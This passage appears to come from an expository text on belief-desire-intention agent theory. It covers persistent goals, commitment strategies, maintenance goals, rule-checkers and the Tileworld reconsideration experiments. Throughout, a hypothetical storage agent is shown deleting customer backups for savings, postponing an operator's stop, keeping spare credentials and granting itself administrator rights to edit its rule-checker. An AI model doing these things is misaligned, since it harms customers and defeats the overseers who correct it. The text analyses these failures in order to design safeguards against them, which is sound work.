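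If the storage agent's goal included keeping the backups readable, the program would flag deleting the encryption keys as a risk unless someone had certified the deletion as harmless to the backups. Garland and Lesh proved that if a plan has no such risks and none from unlisted requirements, and it succeeds under the recorded descriptions, it will also succeed under the complete ones. The proof assumes that everything the experts recorded is correct.

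The program would also flag compression if nobody had certified it, so an agent that rejected every risky plan might have very little left to do. Garland and Lesh instead have the agent prefer plans with fewer risks, which is sensible for completing a task but too weak to guarantee C1.

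## How commitments persist, and how a prohibition becomes one

A conflict check can compare a new subgoal only with commitments the agent still holds. If the storage agent has dropped C1, the backup commitment, by Wednesday, even a perfect check will let it delete the backups on Thursday. Around 1990, AI researchers worked out exact rules for when an agent may drop an intention. They designed these rules for intentions to get something done, such as reducing a bill, and the rules fit prohibitions badly.

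### The persistent goal

The most influential rule comes from Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*. It rests on the idea of a persistent goal, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate in symbols. If *p* is the condition the agent wants to bring about, then

P-GOAL(*p*) ≡ GOAL(LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*p*) ∨ BEL(□¬*p*), ¬GOAL(LATER *p*)).

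BEL marks what the agent believes, and GOAL marks what is true in every future it has chosen to aim for. LATER *p* means that *p* is false now but will be true later, and □¬*p* means that *p* is false from now on. BEFORE(*a*, *b*) means that if *b* ever comes true, *a* comes true first. In words, the agent wants *p* to be true later, believes that it is false now, and will go on wanting it until it believes that *p* has come true or never will.

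Suppose the storage agent has a persistent goal that the monthly bill be at most $7,000. It may drop this goal only when it believes that the bill has come down to that level or that it never can, even if the work becomes difficult or a preferable task comes up.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, call this agent fanatically committed. They add a condition *q*, usually the agent's reason for having the goal, and also let the agent drop *p* once it believes *q* is false. If the storage agent wants free disk space only to reduce the bill, it can drop that goal once it believes the operator has cancelled the target. They define an intention to act as a persistent goal to have done the action while believing throughout that one was doing it, so an agent that compressed the old files by accident would not have carried out an intention to compress them.

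The requirement that the agent believe *p* to be false causes trouble with repeated actions. Munindar Singh pointed out in 1992 that it prevents an agent from intentionally doing the same thing twice in a row, because the agent already believes it has done it. An agent that has just run a backup, for example, could not intend to run another. Creel and colleagues solve this by attaching an expected outcome to each action. A lumberjack who swings an axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time, and a second backup copies files created since the first.

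### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a separate attitude rather than defining it through goals and beliefs. They model the future as a tree whose branches are the courses of events open to the agent. Something is optional if it happens on at least one branch and inevitable if it happens on all of them. The formula INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*), where ◇ means "at some time", describes an agent that intends *p* to come true eventually, whichever of its intended branches it follows.

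They define three strategies for keeping such an intention, all with the same form:

INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*) ⊃ inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*) U *r*).

Here ⊃ means "if … then" and U means "until", so an agent with the intention keeps it until the release condition *r* holds, or forever if *r* never holds. Each strategy has its own release condition.

| Strategy | Release condition *r* | When the agent may drop the intention |
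|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(*p*) | It believes it has achieved *p* |
| Single-minded | BEL(*p*) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇*p*) | It believes it has achieved *p*, or no longer believes *p* is possible |
| Open-minded | BEL(*p*) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇*p*) | It believes it has achieved *p*, or no longer has *p* as a goal |

Suppose the storage agent intends to compress the old files and then learns that it can't compress their format. A single-minded agent gives up. An open-minded agent gives up too, and would also have done so if it had merely stopped wanting the files compressed. A blind agent carries on, but because an agent in this logic can intend only what it believes it can achieve, it has to ignore what it has learned. Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents*, describe the blindly committed agent as one that denies any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments.

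Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent gives up a little more easily than Cohen and Levesque's agent. It only has to stop believing that *p* is possible, while Cohen and Levesque's has to believe that *p* will never come true. If the storage agent doesn't know whether the files are in the awkward format, it may stop believing that it can compress them but not yet believe that it can't.

Rao and Georgeff also assume that an agent eventually drops every intention, so that it can't put off acting forever. From this they prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has achieved whatever it intends, and will actually have achieved it if its beliefs are always true. They admit that the result is less useful than it looks, because the proof never uses the assumption that the agent acts on its intentions. Singh similarly objected to a theorem of Cohen and Levesque's under which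 an improbable event can be guaranteed to happen merely because an agent has it as a persistent goal.

An agent can combine strategies, for instance by being open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the means, or by keeping an end while changing the means. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, imagine a thirsty agent that goes to a shop for a can of soda and finds the soda sold out, although the shop has bottled water. It would be foolish to wait for a delivery or to give up on quenching its thirst. Their programming language therefore lets the agent drop the goal of getting soda but keep the goal of quenching its thirst.

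That is sensible behaviour, but it also explains why agents keep generating harmful subgoals. A storage agent that can't compress the old files stays committed to the $7,000 target and looks for another way to reach it, such as deleting the backups. The commitment to the target persists by the same rules that are supposed to preserve C1, so if C1 is easier to drop than the target, the agent's persistence works against the customers' interests.

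### Side effects that the agent foresees

Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but she doesn't therefore intend the pain. If the filling turned out to be painless, she wouldn't look for pain elsewhere. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) considers it crucial for both Bratman and Cohen and Levesque that an agent who intends *p* and believes that *p* implies *q* should not thereby be committed to intending *q*.

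The two theories differ in how they let a patient intend a filling without intending the pain she expects. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent aims only for futures it believes possible, so a patient who is sure that the filling will hurt aims only for futures that include pain. The only reason she doesn't intend the pain is that she isn't committed to it in the long run, and can stop aiming for futures with pain if she stops believing that fillings hurt. Rao and Georgeff object that this doesn't help a patient who will always believe that fillings hurt. In their own logic, the futures an agent intends may include some that it doesn't believe possible. If one of these has a filling and no pain, then no belief, however firm or lasting, forces the patient to intend the pain. She can still use the belief, for instance by taking a painkiller with her.

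For the storage agent, a rule against *intending* to lose customer data would therefore be too weak. The agent could delete the old encryption keys to save money, fully expecting the backups to become unreadable but without intending it. A prohibition has to cover everything the agent expects to result from its actions.

An intention to keep the backups readable does cover it. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the agent must have an intended course of action within each world it believes possible. If deleting the keys ruins the backups in all of those worlds, none of them contains a course of action that includes the deletion and leaves the backups readable, so the agent can't intend both. Likewise, the patient who is certain that fillings hurt need not intend the pain, but she can't intend both to have the filling and to stay free of pain. The logic doesn't determine which of the two intentions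 the agent should give up. If the agent has already dropped C1, there is no conflict, and the loss of the backups is just another side effect.

### How a prohibition lapses

An ordinary intention ends when the agent achieves it, but an agent never finishes complying with a prohibition. An agent forbidden to lose files may have lost none by Wednesday and still lose some on Thursday. To store a prohibition as an intention, a designer has to find a condition the agent can aim for.

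The obvious candidate, that every customer file has a backup, can't be a persistent goal if it is already true on Monday, because the agent would have to believe that it was false. Programming languages for agents can have the same problem. In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues write a goal as Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*), which means that the agent tries the plans *P* until the success condition *s* or the failure condition *f* is true. Their example is a hungry cat that sets out for the food on a table, finds some on a shelf on the way, and rightly abandons the rest of its plan. But a goal whose success condition already holds succeeds immediately, so the storage agent would drop C1 on Monday morning because every file already had a backup.

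Rao and Georgeff's three rules apply to intentions that some condition *p* will eventually be true. If the designer substitutes "from now on, no customer file is lost" for *p*, the agent intends that there will eventually be a time after which no file is lost. It could satisfy that intention by deleting every customer file, because no files would remain to be lost.

A better candidate is the condition that the task is over and no customer file was lost during it, where a file counts as lost once it has no restorable backup. This condition can't be true before Friday, so the agent can hold it as an intention all week, and the intention rules out deleting the backups. But if there are 40,000 customer files and a disk failure on Tuesday destroys the only backup of one of them, the condition can never come true. A single-minded agent then stops believing that it is possible and drops the intention.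 On Wednesday, deleting the other 39,999 backups would save $3,500 a month and would no longer conflict with anything the agent intends.

An open-minded agent also drops the prohibition once it believes the file is gone, because in Rao and Georgeff's logic an agent can't keep a goal it believes is impossible. A blind agent keeps the prohibition, but only by refusing to believe that the file is gone. By their theorem, it will eventually believe that it finished the task without losing anything, and it would tell an operator so if asked.

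The agent only has to believe the loss occurred, so a false report of a disk failure would also release it from the commitment. Correcting the report might not restore the commitment, because Rao and Georgeff's rules cover how an agent keeps intentions, not how it forms them, and so don't require it to readopt an intention it has dropped. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* (2007) is one of the works that consider how an agent might readopt a goal it previously believed impossible.

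### Restating the condition at every step

The prohibition lapsed because its condition reached back to the start of the task. If *L*(*t*) means that a customer file is lost at step *t*, and the task has *T* steps, the condition was

¬*L*(1) ∧ ¬*L*(2) ∧ … ∧ ¬*L*(*T*).

A single loss makes this false for good. At each step *t*, the agent could instead adopt

¬*L*(*t*) ∧ ¬*L*(*t* + 1) ∧ … ∧ ¬*L*(*T*),

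which leaves out the past. On Wednesday, after the disk failure, the agent can still avoid any further loss, so it can adopt the restated condition, and the condition rules out deleting the remaining backups. As with the lumberjack's strokes, each step has a condition of its own.

Rao and Georgeff don't propose such a rule, but a designer can write one in their notation, where □ means "from now on":

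inevitable □ (BEL(optional □¬*L*) ⊃ INTEND(inevitable □¬*L*)).

At every moment on every branch, the agent intends to avoid losses from then on if it believes it can. The agent doesn't have to carry the intention over, because the rule produces it again at each moment. The designer also has to change the assumption that an agent eventually drops every intention. Rao and Georgeff note that this assumption also covers maintenance goals, and that restricting it to intentions to perform actions would exempt them.

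Suppose a second disk is failing on Thursday, and the agent can't save the last backup of one file on it. The agent no longer believes it can avoid all further losses, so the rule doesn't protect the other 39,998 files until that file is lost. Giving each file its own condition closes this remaining gap, because an agent that can't save one file is then released only from its commitment to that file.

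Settled intentions were meant to save effort, but an agent that restates 40,000 conditions at every step loses that benefit. The extra work makes sense only if the aim is to prevent harm. A program could reduce it by checking only the files the next action might affect, if it knows which those are.

### Four kinds of standing commitment

If the agent can revise the rule that restates C1, it can drop that rule like any other intention. Designers therefore have to decide where to store the rule and who controls it. Rao and Georgeff divide a commitment into the condition the agent commits to maintain and the condition under which it gives the commitment up. Designs vary in both conditions, and in when they make the comparison.

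| Form | What it checks | When | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal policy | The present choice against a general intention | Whenever an occasion of the relevant kind comes up | The agent, through its own deliberation |
| Reactive maintenance goal | The agent's beliefs about the present against a condition | When those beliefs change | Whoever writes the rule, including any exceptions in it |
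| Proactive maintenance goal | The predicted effects of a plan against a condition | Before the agent adopts the plan | Whoever writes the rule |
| Norm or obligation | The agent's desires and plans against what others require of it | While the agent is choosing its goals | Whoever issued it, or the agent if its design ranks desires higher |
| Separate rule-checker | Each action against a list of rules | Just before the action | Whoever controls the list |

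#### Personal policies

Bratman's policies don't lapse after one breach. If the diner with the one-glass policy has a second glass on Monday, the policy still applies on Tuesday, because each dinner is a new occasion. In this respect, a policy suits the storage agent better than an intention to get through the week without a loss. But the diner also decides when to make an exception. If the storage agent considers only the bill and the deadline, $3,500 a month will look like an excellent reason to make an exception.

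#### Maintenance goals

A reactive maintenance goal repairs a breach after it happens. Sardina and Padgham give their agents a library of rules, each of which proposes a new goal when the agent comes to hold a particular belief. In one example, an idle cleaning robot that believes a room is dirty considers adopting the goal of getting it clean. A breach triggers the rule rather than cancelling it. A similar rule for C1 would have the storage agent make a backup whenever it noticed a customer file without one. That works well for new files, but it can't help once the agent has destroyed the last copy of an old one.

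Exceptions in such a rule can also undermine it. The cleaning robot considers the goal only when it isn't busy, and the goal fails if other work turns up. That is reasonable for a dirty floor, but a storage agent with the same exceptions, working toward a Friday deadline, might leave a backup missing all week.

A proactive maintenance goal makes the agent look ahead. Simon Duff, James Harland and John Thangarajah distinguished it from the reactive kind in 2006. Suppose the backup server has 500 GB free, tonight's backup needs 120 GB, and the storage agent is considering moving 450 GB of logs there. With a reactive goal, the agent moves the logs and frees space only after the backup fails. If a disk fails in the meantime, the day's new files are lost. With a proactive goal, the agent works out beforehand that the move would leave only 50 GB, so it moves at most 380 GB.

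Like the earlier conflict checks, this works only if the agent has the right information, here the size of tonight's backup and which plans use the server.

Maintenance goals can create instrumental subgoals of their own. An agent that has to keep every customer file backed up can do so only while it is running and has access to the servers. C1 therefore gives it a reason to postpone a scheduled stop and to keep spare credentials, two of the six subgoals that worried the operator. A rule that only forbids the agent to destroy backups gives it no such reason, because an agent that has stopped destroys nothing. The more actively an agent protects the backups, the more its designer needs to make sure that C3, the commitment to stop when told, takes precedence.

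#### Norms and obligations

A prohibition that an agent holds only as a wish may have no effect on its plans. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (Van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot that intends to buy food and, two steps later, cleaning equipment, but has money for only one of them. The two intentions are still coherent if the robot can rob a bank in between. If that is the only way to make both purchases, the robot's beliefs and intentions together imply that it will commit the robbery, even though it wants to avoid doing so under all circumstances. The robot's aversion to robbery is neither a belief nor an intention, so the consistency test does not include it.

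One response is to store requirements from other people separately. The BOID architecture, which Jan Broersen and colleagues proposed in 2001, adds obligations to beliefs, intentions and desires. Each component applies its own rules to the situation, and a preset order of priority resolves conflicts between the results. If the storage agent is "social", its obligations override its desires and it keeps the backups however strong its desire for the saving, whereas a "selfish" agent ranks desires above obligations and deletes them. If existing intentions rank above obligations, an agent that has adopted a plan to delete the backups will carry it out even if the operator forbids it the next day.

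An obligation also persists after a breach more naturally than an intention does. A person who has broken a promise was still obliged to keep it, and may now owe an apology as well. Similarly, if the storage agent lost one customer's file, it would still have obligations to the other customers and could also become obliged to report the loss.

Operators may want to tell an agent how to work as well as what to achieve. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2005) describes a BDI agent to which users can delegate tasks and separately give "advice", meaning guidance and preferences about how to carry the tasks out. C1 could be given as advice, but advice that expresses a preference is something to weigh, and the company would want C1 to be binding.

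#### Separate rule-checkers

The most direct way to make a rule binding is to add a rule-checker that the agent's deliberation can't overrule. The agent plans as usual, but a separate component checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any that would break a rule. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" is a design for such a checker in armed military robots, where it blocks attacks that would violate the laws of war.

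The checker acts after the agent has weighed its options, so unlike the 1988 compatibility filter, it saves no effort. It also has no override, whereas the filter did. Because it tests individual actions, it also catches a deletion inside a recipe that the filter never examined. Its rules aren't goals that the agent can achieve or find impossible, so they still apply after an earlier loss.

The checker can only prevent actions, but C1 sometimes requires them. New customer files need backups, and a checker that blocks deletions won't create them. A storage agent would need a maintenance goal to create the backups and a checker to stop it from destroying them.

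Testing one action at a time can also come too late. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent cancels the server that holds the backups, effective Friday, planning to copy them to a cheaper one before then. A checker that tests only immediate effects allows this, because every backup is still in place. On Thursday the agent discovers that the cheaper server is too small. If the agent does nothing more, the backups will disappear on Friday, and the checker will have no action to block. A proactive check on Tuesday might have prevented this by comparing the sizes of the two servers.

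Finally, if the storage agent can edit the list of rules, its deliberation can overrule the checker. Its fourth subgoal, granting itself administrator rights, would let it make such edits and so bypass every other rule. The checker must block that action for the other rules to hold.

### Telling the operator

Even a commitment that only the operator may lift can become impossible to keep, for example when a failing disk prevents the agent from saving a file. A single-minded agent then drops the commitment without telling anyone. Levesque and colleagues found the same weakness in teams. In their example, two drivers travel in convoy, and one leads because the other doesn't know the way home. If the leader realises that he doesn't know the way either, the rules for individual intentions let him give up and speed off, leaving the other driver puzzled.

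They therefore define a joint commitment that no member can end privately. A member who concludes that the team has achieved the goal, or that the goal is impossible, drops it but takes on a new persistent goal of making this known to the others. The team's commitment ends only when all members believe that the goal is achieved, or all believe that it is impossible, and each knows that the others believe the same. The members can agree on other grounds for ending it, such as an expiry date.

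If the storage agent held C1 jointly with the operator, the disk failure on Tuesday would commit the agent to reporting the loss, and the operator could then restate C1 for the remaining files. Levesque and colleagues assume that the members can always reach each other eventually. Their definition doesn't restrict what the agent may do with the other 39,999 backups while it waits for an answer, so the agent would still need a rule that keeps protecting them.

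## When an agent should reopen a settled intention

Rao and Georgeff's rules determine when an agent may drop an intention. An agent also has to decide when to reconsider one, because reconsideration takes time and effort even if it changes nothing. In the 1988 architecture, the filter override does this by sending some incompatible options to deliberation anyway. Bratman and colleagues did not specify which ones, and later researchers tested several policies in simulations. They sought the policy that gets the most work done, which may not be the one that best protects customers' backups.

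### Rosie's repair job

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Her first task is to fix a terminal with a faulty screen. She assumes the picture tube has burnt out, decides to replace it, and brings a new one. When she arrives, she discovers another way to do the job. The story has six versions, and in each the new option is incompatible with her plan, so it fails the compatibility filter.

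| What Rosie discovers | Does it trigger the override? | Would deliberation change her plan? | Would the change repay the effort? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | Yes, she would turn it up | Yes | Caution pays |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Yes, repair is slightly better | No, the comparison is complicated | Caution doesn't pay |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | No | No change to make | Caution doesn't pay |
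| There is a spare tube, worse than hers | No | No | No change to make | Boldness pays |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | No | Yes | Yes | Boldness doesn't pay |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better, but comparing them would hold up important work | No | Yes | No | Boldness pays |

Rosie is cautious when she reconsiders her intention and bold when she doesn't. When the tube is repairable, she makes the better repair, but the decision takes so long that she should have just replaced the tube. In the last version of the example, she fits the inferior tube and is right not to have checked. Bratman and colleagues therefore don't fault an agent for sometimes acting on a worse option than one it knew about.

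### Why every override makes mistakes

An ideal override would make Rosie reconsider only for the contrast control and for the better tube that is easy to compare. Bratman and colleagues consider this impossible. They point out that if the override fired only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, Rosie could adopt every option that triggered it without deliberating. The override would already have done the deliberation, but it is meant to take much less effort than deliberation does.

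An affordable override has to rely on rough signs, so it treats alike some cases that deliberation would tell apart. Suppose that comparing two tubes takes Rosie ten minutes, and that one spare in five is good enough to save her 40 minutes of later repairs. If she can't tell beforehand which spares are good, then comparing saves her an average of 0.2 × 40, or eight minutes, and costs her ten. She should ignore spare tubes, even though she will miss a real saving one time in five. If a good spare saved 100 minutes, the average saving would be 20 minutes and she should always compare, even though four comparisons in five would be wasted. In general, if *p* is the chance that deliberation leads to a change, *g* the average gain when it does, and *d* the cost of deliberating, reconsidering is a good policy when

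*pg* > *d*.

A designer can adjust how sensitive the override is. Making it less sensitive reduces wasted deliberation but makes missed opportunities more likely, and making it more sensitive has the opposite effect. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the agent might eventually make this adjustment itself, raising the override's thresholds when it notices too much wasted deliberation and lowering them when it notices too many missed opportunities.

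### The Tileworld experiments

To compare policies, researchers needed a world whose rate of change they could control. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, one such world, in 1990. A simulated agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes to score points. Holes appear and disappear, so a better hole may open while the agent is heading for another, or its target may vanish before the agent arrives.

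Pollack and Ringuette's agent used the 1988 architecture. As Cariani explains, its override fired when

score of the new hole − score of the current hole > *v*,

where *v* is a threshold set by the experimenter. A high threshold makes the agent bold. If *v* is minus infinity, every new hole goes to deliberation.

Deliberation could take more into account. In the more sophisticated of two versions, the agent calculated a "likely value" for each hole *h*:

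LV(*h*) = score(*h*) / (dist(*a*, *h*) + Σ 2 × dist(*h*, *t*)).

Here dist(*a*, *h*) is the distance from the agent to the hole, and the sum adds a return trip between the hole and each tile *t* needed to fill it. Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 6 points that is 3 squares away and needs one tile, which lies 2 squares from the hole. The hole's likely value is 6/(3 + 4), or about 0.86. Then a hole worth 10 points appears 10 squares away, with its tile 5 squares from it, so its likely value is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. With a threshold of 3, the new hole triggers the override because it is worth 4 points more, but after deliberating the agent keeps the old one. It has wasted time deliberating, as Rosie does when she considers repairing a tube that will soon fail again.

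A calculation this short takes little effort, and Pollack and Ringuette accepted that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is extremely simple.

In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff simplified the task by removing the tiles, so the agent scored by reaching a hole. They also replaced the override with a schedule. A cautious agent reconsidered at every step, a bold agent only when it had finished its plan, and agents in between after a fixed number of steps. Bold agents did better in worlds that changed slowly, where reconsidering mostly wasted time, and cautious agents did better in worlds that changed very quickly.

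In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack returned to the original kind of filter in a more complicated Tileworld. The experiment ran 51 trials for each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance. The least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed seldom reconsidered before completing its plan.

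The most committed agent did better on average at every rate of change. For some rates, the table gives the *t* statistic, which compares the difference between the two agents with the random variation in their scores.

| Rate of change | *t* | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | No |
| 3 | 3.13 | Yes |
| 10 | 5.73 | Yes |
| 20 | 7.00 | Yes |
| 40 | 3.16 | Yes |
| 50 | 2.26 | Yes |
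| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | No |

Commitment helped most when the world changed at a moderate rate. Pollack explains that a slowly changing world presents few options and leaves enough time to consider them, so the filter saves little. As change speeds up, the agent has more options and less time to consider each, so the filter saves more. But when change is very fast, the agent completes only a small share of the available tasks, so it loses more by missing a good opportunity.

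The difference was not significant in the slowest or the fastest world, for separate reasons. In the slowest world, the agent could sometimes complete every task, so scores varied widely, and that variation could have hidden a real benefit. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything, so commitment could have little effect on their scores.

Pollack had extended the task because the original Tileworld gave the agent little to deliberate about. Its only goal was to fill holes, and a hole earned the same score however the agent filled it. In the later version, tiles and holes had shapes, and matching them earned extra points. The agent could carry several tiles at once, but that used more fuel, so it had to visit a filling station. It could also build stockpiles. With more goals to compare and more ways of achieving each, the agent had more to gain from a filter that reduced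 deliberation. Pollack's results confirm Kinny and Georgeff's finding that commitment can improve performance. Unlike their bold agents, however, her most committed agent did not fall behind in very fast worlds.

### Reconsideration as reasoning about reasoning

A fixed policy has to suit every situation the agent meets. In 2001 Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, designed an agent that chooses how committed to be as it goes along. They adapted a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, which treats deliberation as another action the agent can take. By default the agent takes the next step of its plan. The estimated value of deliberating instead is

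*V* = *B* − *T*,

where *B* is the expected improvement over that step and *T* is the cost of the time spent deliberating. If *V* is positive, the agent deliberates. Otherwise it acts.

The agent can't calculate *B* exactly without doing the deliberation, so it has to use an estimate. In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge's agent carries on towards its target if

distance to the target < average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes,

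counting the holes expected to have appeared since it last deliberated. Suppose the target is 4 squares away and the average square is 10 squares away. After two new holes, the right-hand side is 5, so the agent carries on. If a third appears before it has moved any closer, the right-hand side falls to 3.3 and it reconsiders.

Schut and Wooldridge tested this agent on a 20 by 20 grid, with 25 trials of 15,000 steps each at varying rates of change. When planning took no time, it outperformed both a bold and a cautious agent at every rate. The bold agent beat the cautious one until the rate of change reached about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80, then fell behind. When planning was slower, the adaptive agent filled about as many holes as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

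These results compare agents only with one another. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons wanted to compare agents with the best possible behaviour. They modelled Tileworld as a Markov decision process, which lists every state of the world and the probable results of each action in that state, so that a program can calculate the best action for each state. An *n* by *n* grid has *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states, because the agent can be on any square and each square may or may not contain a hole. That is about a million states for a 4 by 4 grid and about 10¹⁶ for a 7 by 7 grid. Exact calculation was already impractical for the 7 by 7 grid, so they used approximations, such as considering only the three nearest holes.

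On the 7 by 7 grid, the best approximation outperformed Schut and Wooldridge's BDI agent even when that agent could plan instantly. On a 20 by 20 grid, the BDI agent was far better in slow worlds and never worse in fast ones. An agent that commits to one target at a time doesn't need to evaluate every possible state, so it can still use information from all of a large grid. This supports the original argument that settled intentions save effort when a problem is too large to solve exactly.

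### Cariani's rule

Cariani objects that Schut and Wooldridge's estimates are somewhat arbitrary. The average distance and the number of new holes affect the value of deliberating, but so do the scores of the holes and how close the new ones are. Their rule also makes an agent at the edge of the grid more likely to stick to its plan, because squares are further from it on average. More fundamentally, Cariani doubts that calling the comparison "metareasoning" explains anything, since the agent is only running a simple test on its surroundings.

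He also rejects the earlier policies as general theories. Reconsidering on a schedule takes no account of what has changed. Comparing scores works only for some tasks. If an agent needs two more points and must reach its target as soon as possible, a nearby hole worth two is more useful than a distant one worth ten. A designer could instead compare how desirable the options are overall, but that takes nearly as much effort as deliberation.

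Cariani proposes comparing options on one dimension at a time, using only dimensions that the agent can assess at almost no cost. An incompatible option *o* triggers the override if, on at least one such dimension *i*,

*dᵢ*(*o*) − *dᵢ*(*current intention*) > *τᵢ*,

where *dᵢ* measures how good something is on that dimension and *τᵢ* is the threshold for it. Suppose an agent is heading for a hole worth 5 points that is 9 squares away, with thresholds of 3 points and 4 squares. A new hole worth 6 points appears 2 squares away. The gain of 1 point is too small to trigger the override, but the new hole is 7 squares closer, so the agent reconsiders. It doesn't have to work out how many points a shorter journey is worth unless it gets as far as deliberating.

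The override compares each option only with the intention that answers the same question, such as which hole to fill next. If the agent hasn't settled that question, the override does nothing, because ordinary deliberation will settle it later. Cariani also allows an agent to use a rough model of its preferences for the override and its full preferences for deliberation.

Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case of this one in which points are the only dimension. Cariani hasn't tested the more general rule in simulations, but says that simulated comparisons are urgently needed. The designer still has to choose the dimensions and thresholds, and a poor choice could make the agent reconsider constantly or almost never.

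### Learning when to plan

More recent systems can learn when to deliberate instead of relying on a designer's thresholds. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a controller to choose between a fast neural network and a slower planner. The controller receives a measure of the network's uncertainty, the agent's distance from the goal, and a short history of these readings and its own choices. In navigation tasks, agents with this controller reached goals sooner than agents that always planned or never did. As the fast network improved, the controller used the planner less often.

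In *Learning When to Plan*, a study of agents built on large language models, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent should make a new plan when the expected improvement outweighs the added computation, delay and instability. Rosie's story includes the computation and delay but not the instability. An agent that keeps changing its plan may go back and forth between subgoals and finish none of them, even if each change looks sensible at the time.

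In tests with the language model Llama 3.3, Paglieri and colleagues found that planning at an intermediate frequency worked better than planning at every step or never. They ran each setting 100 times in two simulated environments, a graph to explore and a survival game. They then trained a smaller model to decide when to plan. By contrast, *PilotRL* (2025) reports that another trained language model's success rate fell by about 15 per cent when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. The *PilotRL* method normally updates the plan at every step, so the slower schedules may have put it at a disadvantage.

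Such comparisons are also hard to interpret because an agent that replans more often usually does more computation. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) examines this in a simulated block-pushing task. Replanning at every step beat replanning every four steps. But when the slower schedule used extra rounds of search to match the total computation, the difference shrank to half a task, with an uncertainty range from −5.5 to +6.7 tasks. Giving the slower schedule more candidate plans instead left it 10.2 tasks behind. At least part of the apparent benefit of frequent reconsideration can therefore come from additional search. *PilotRL*'s comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

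### When a harmful option pays well

These experiments all scored agents on task performance. No hole in Tileworld was forbidden or harmful to fill, so the results can't show which policy makes an agent keep to a rule. Even the advantage of bold agents is ambiguous, because a single setting controls how readily the agent reconsiders both C1 and its savings target. A bold agent will keep protecting the backups, but it will also keep looking for ways to reach the target, including harmful ones.

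An override based on value is especially risky. Suppose the storage agent plans to delete the duplicate logs and compress the old files, saving $3,100 a month. Deleting the customer backups would save $3,500, but the filter drops this option because it conflicts with C1. An override that uses Pollack and Ringuette's rule, with dollars in place of points, would compare the $400 difference with a threshold. A threshold of $300 would send the deletion to deliberation and reopen C1, but a threshold of $500 would not.

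The higher threshold is safe only while the figures stay as they are. If compression is impossible, the harmless plan saves only $1,200, and the difference rises to $2,300. The override then reopens C1 just when the agent has the strongest reason to break it. If the company grows until all the savings are ten times larger, the difference is $4,000 even with compression available. A fixed threshold commits the designer to a dollar difference at which the agent will reconsider its commitment, and the designer may not have thought about that amount.

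Under Cariani's rule, the result also depends on which question the agent is deciding. If the question is how to reduce the bill, the agent compares deleting the backups with the plan that saves $3,100, and the difference is $400. If the question is what to do with the backups, it compares deleting them with keeping them. Keeping them saves nothing, so the difference is $3,500, and the agent reopens C1 even with a threshold of $3,000.

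His rule also considers gains separately from losses. Deleting the backups would be disastrous for data protection, but a large enough saving would still trigger the override. Adding a dimension can therefore make reconsideration more likely but never less. Postponing the operator's stop might trigger the override if the designer adds working time as a dimension, and taking administrator rights might trigger it if she adds access to files, although neither saves money directly. This is reasonable when the override's only purpose is to find options worth a closer look. To prevent harm, the designer could also require that an option not make things worse on certain protected dimensions. That would work only if the agent could assess those dimensions correctly, and an action's important effects are often hidden.

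Triggering the override only sends the deletion to deliberation, which may still reject it. But the danger remains even if deliberation is usually right, because every reconsideration is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the agent reaches the wrong decision about the backups once in every 100 times it deliberates about them, and that its mistakes are independent. If it reconsiders C1 on each of 250 working days in a year, the chance of at least one wrong decision is

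1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

If it reconsiders four times a year, the chance is about 4 per cent. A wasted reconsideration takes some of Rosie's time, but for the storage agent it also carries a risk of permanent loss.

Other triggers create different risks. Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent deliberates from scratch at every step, so if C1 were among the intentions it reconsidered, it would reopen C1 each time, even with no tempting alternative. If an agent reconsiders only when a plan fails, a higher payoff no longer prompts it to do so. But if it applies this rule to C1 itself, a lost file could reopen the whole commitment, as in the disk failure described earlier. Learned triggers are harder to inspect. Paglieri and colleagues train their agent to maximise task rewards minus a penalty for planning, so it learns to avoid a harmful plan only if the harm lowers its reward.

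Letting the agent adjust its own thresholds, as Bratman and colleagues suggest, could make matters worse. An agent judged by its savings would count each month it kept the backups as a missed opportunity. It would then lower its threshold until it reconsidered C1.

### Commitments exempt from the override

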